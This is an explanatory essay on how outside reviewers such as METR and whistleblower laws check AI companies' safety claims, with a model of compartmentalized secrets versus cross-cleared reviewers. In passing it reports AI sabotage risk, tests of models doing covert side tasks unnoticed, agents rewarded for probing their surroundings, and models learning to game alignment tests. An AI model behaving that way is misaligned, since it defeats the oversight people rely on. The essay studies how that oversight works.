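An outside reader can check a company's public account against material the public can't see. METR did this twice for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage.

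METR read a draft of an internal critique and the full report, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting arguments weak. Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

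In the review's redaction statement, METR judged that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had downsides for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. METR also said that the hidden text had not greatly influenced its conclusions. Readers of the public version could therefore be fairly confident that the marked redactions didn't hide a reason to reject the argument.

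But a redaction statement covers only what a company has marked as removed. Anthropic privately told METR that a scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of tasks, and that a test of the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems. METR mentioned both facts in its review but did not assess whether Anthropic should have included such private information in its own report.

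The second review is better evidence of this limit, because the text had no marked redactions for METR to judge. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk by automating research. The claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to the public report, none of them believed the model met the threshold of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months with modest improvements to its tools.

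METR saw the survey questions and summaries of what happened afterward. Five employees initially gave answers other than "unlikely", and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short, but Anthropic counted that person with the others. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", so even a unanimous result would have been compatible with a risk of almost 50%.

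METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but called the evidence presented for it inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, no one had reported that the model had automated an important field. Readers would have learned none of this from a redaction statement alone. METR could find the miscount because Anthropic gave it details of the survey and answered its questions.

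Anthropic could have vetoed either review, but a veto would have been conspicuous because the company had let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way. Anthropic's current policy lets reviewers publish anything except confidential information. It requires an outside review only in limited circumstances, mainly when a report covers models that can largely automate AI research and omits information important to judging the risk. The policy also lets Anthropic divide the report among reviewers by expertise, and if it does, no outsider has to read the whole report.

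In both reviews, METR checked an argument that Anthropic had written. It could find weak reasoning, but not a closed security ticket that Anthropic's own writers didn't know about. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, after the break-in, METR called for independent investigators to have much wider access, so that they could run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, so it would suit serious incidents better than routine releases.

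### Reports that go around the chain of command

An employee who recognizes a danger may find that nobody in charge will listen. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its safety policy anonymously and choose among several recipients. If the report is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic (2026) has also added a way to make informal inquiries, which may suit someone who suspects a problem but isn't ready to accuse anyone.

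The law provides further routes, though its coverage is uneven:

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in its final form in March 2026 and due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
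| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary, but the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2, 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission and, where appropriate, national authorities |

*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies may not punish them for reporting a danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers if the employees have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger". Luskin (2025) welcomes the secure reporting channels and the duty to post employees' rights at work, but argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the protections fall short.

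Whistleblower law does little for someone who has seen only one weak sign of danger. The security engineer in the underperformance case had seen an agent open a folder it was allowed to open, which isn't reasonable cause to believe there is a danger. The law's protection is useful after someone has put the signs together and the company has refused to act.

SB 53 also covers few companies. As of January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to meet its definition of a frontier developer, and only OpenAI counted as a large one, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). Large developers must also send the state quarterly summaries of their risk assessments. From 2027, California will publish anonymized annual summaries of reported incidents, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The annual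 summaries could reveal a pattern across several companies, but only in incidents that the companies themselves had recognized.

New York's law will let the public, as well as companies, report incidents, and every report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes both rules. Public reports could help in a case like the Hugging Face attack, where the victim noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. But a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The law is also in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace state AI rules with federal ones.

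Europe's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets some shorter deadlines. Companies that sign it have five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, and two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. They are also expected to let staff challenge decisions and to remind staff of the whistleblower policy, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Companies that don't sign must find another way to show that they comply with the law, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

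The European Commission wants companies to keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong, because early signs of a serious incident are often scattered and easily lost, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A register of flags would be one way to do this.

Legislators can also ask questions after an incident, but they depend on the company to answer fully. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in 2026 and disclosed three security incidents. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not fully explained which models, dates and kinds of tests the review covered, and had not said whether these were the only incidents. Without those details, outsiders could not tell what the review had left out.

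### A company of 500 people

Suppose an AI company has 500 employees in five compartments of 100. Each compartment holds a fifth of the company's secrets, by value, and one of five weak signs of the same danger. Anyone who learns three of the signs will recognize the danger.

The company could keep the compartments closed or let everyone read everything. Or it could clear four employees, each from a different compartment, to read everything and give each of them the authority to halt the company's work.

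| | Closed compartments | Open access | Four cross-cleared reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can read a given secret | 100 | 500 | 103 or 104 |
| Signs that one person could join | One | All five | All five |
| Chance that someone recognizes the danger | None | About 11% to 51% | About 16% to 94% |
| Share of secrets one disloyal insider could take | 20% | 100% | 20%, or 100% if the insider is a reviewer |

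Closed compartments work best against an ordinary disloyal employee, but they leave nobody able to recognize the danger, even if everyone in them is careful and honest.

Open access lets anyone recognize the danger but doesn't make it anyone's job. Suppose there are five compartments, each containing one sign of the danger, and ten people in each compartment notice the sign there. If each of them has a 5% chance of coming across any given sign elsewhere, the chance that at least one person learns three or more signs is about 51%. If the 5% falls to 2%, because people are busy or the files are hard to search, that chance drops to about 11%. Whoever recognizes the danger would still have to persuade someone to act. Open access would also let any disloyal employee, or any hacker with one employee's password, take everything.

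The four reviewers depend on reports from the compartments, because they can't read everything that 500 people produce. If each compartment has a 60% chance of reporting its sign, the reviewers will learn of at least three signs about 68% of the time. That rises to 94% if each has an 80% chance of reporting, and falls to 16% if each has a 30% chance. A company that appoints reviewers but punishes false alarms could therefore end up worse off than one with open files.

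Reviewers could also receive too many reports. If every employee filed one a month, each reviewer would have about six to examine every working day, which is manageable. At one a week, each would have 25 a day, and reviewers would start closing reports unread.

The more serious objection is that spies would concentrate on the reviewers. If every employee is equally likely to be disloyal, a disloyal employee could take about 21% of the company's secrets on average. If reviewers are ten times as likely to be disloyal as anyone else, the average rises to 26%. This is still far below the 100% under open access, but there is a small chance that the company would lose everything at once.

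The reviewers are worth that risk only if the danger could do enough harm. Assume a 5% chance each year that such a danger arises, a 60% chance that each compartment reports its sign, and the illustrative leak rate of 0.2% per person a year. Assume also that the reviewers can prevent the harm if they recognize the danger. Under these assumptions, the reviewers are worth having if the danger would cause at least about a fifth as much damage as losing every secret. If spies made the reviewers ten times as likely to leak, the danger would have to cause more than twice as much damage as losing every secret.

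A company may get this calculation wrong even with good numbers, because a stolen secret mostly harms the company, while most of the harm from a dangerous model may fall on other people. It could honestly conclude that reviewers aren't worth the risk to itself, even when they would be well worth it to everyone else. This is a good reason to give regulators or outside auditors some influence over the choice.

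### Weights, techniques and safety evidence

The company can give its reviewers more access to some kinds of secrets than to others. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans to compartmentalize partly by type of asset. If safety evidence makes up a tenth of the value of each compartment's secrets, and reviewers can see only that evidence when they cross compartments, a disloyal reviewer could take 28% of the company's secrets instead of all of them.

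Model weights should usually stay in the tightest compartment, because a safety reviewer rarely needs a copy. Reviewers can test a model on the company's servers, or even retrain it there to bring out hidden abilities, without being able to copy the weights. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need more access, but they can also work on those servers under supervision. Wider access would be justified only if an important test couldn't run there, and even then the company could move the test software to the weights.

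The choice is harder for training techniques, which people can memorize and take with them. Reviewers sometimes need to know what happened in training, for example that OpenAI's agents had sometimes earned rewards for probing their surroundings. But that fact can be stated in one sentence, and a rival would learn very little from it about how to build a model.

A sensible default is to give reviewers a summary of the behavior that training rewarded, without the details of the technique. One or two reviewers could read those details if a model did something the summary didn't explain. Tighter limits would make sense for a technique that gave the company a lead of many months, and looser ones for a technique that competitors had already worked out. If staff suspected that a technique was producing dangerous behavior, the company would be justified in showing it to more specialists despite its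 value.

Safety evidence should be open to all safety and security reviewers unless there is a specific reason to restrict it. If leaked, most test scores, incident logs and odd transcripts would embarrass a company more than they would help a rival. Some evidence would do real harm if it leaked, such as instructions for making a pathogen or details of an unfixed software flaw. The company could restrict those details and share the conclusion with all reviewers.

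Some safety tests should also stay secret from the people who train the models. METR recommended that Anthropic set aside some ways of assessing alignment and never use them to adjust its models. Otherwise a model might learn to pass the tests without becoming safer. The AI agents that help with training shouldn't be able to read those tests either.
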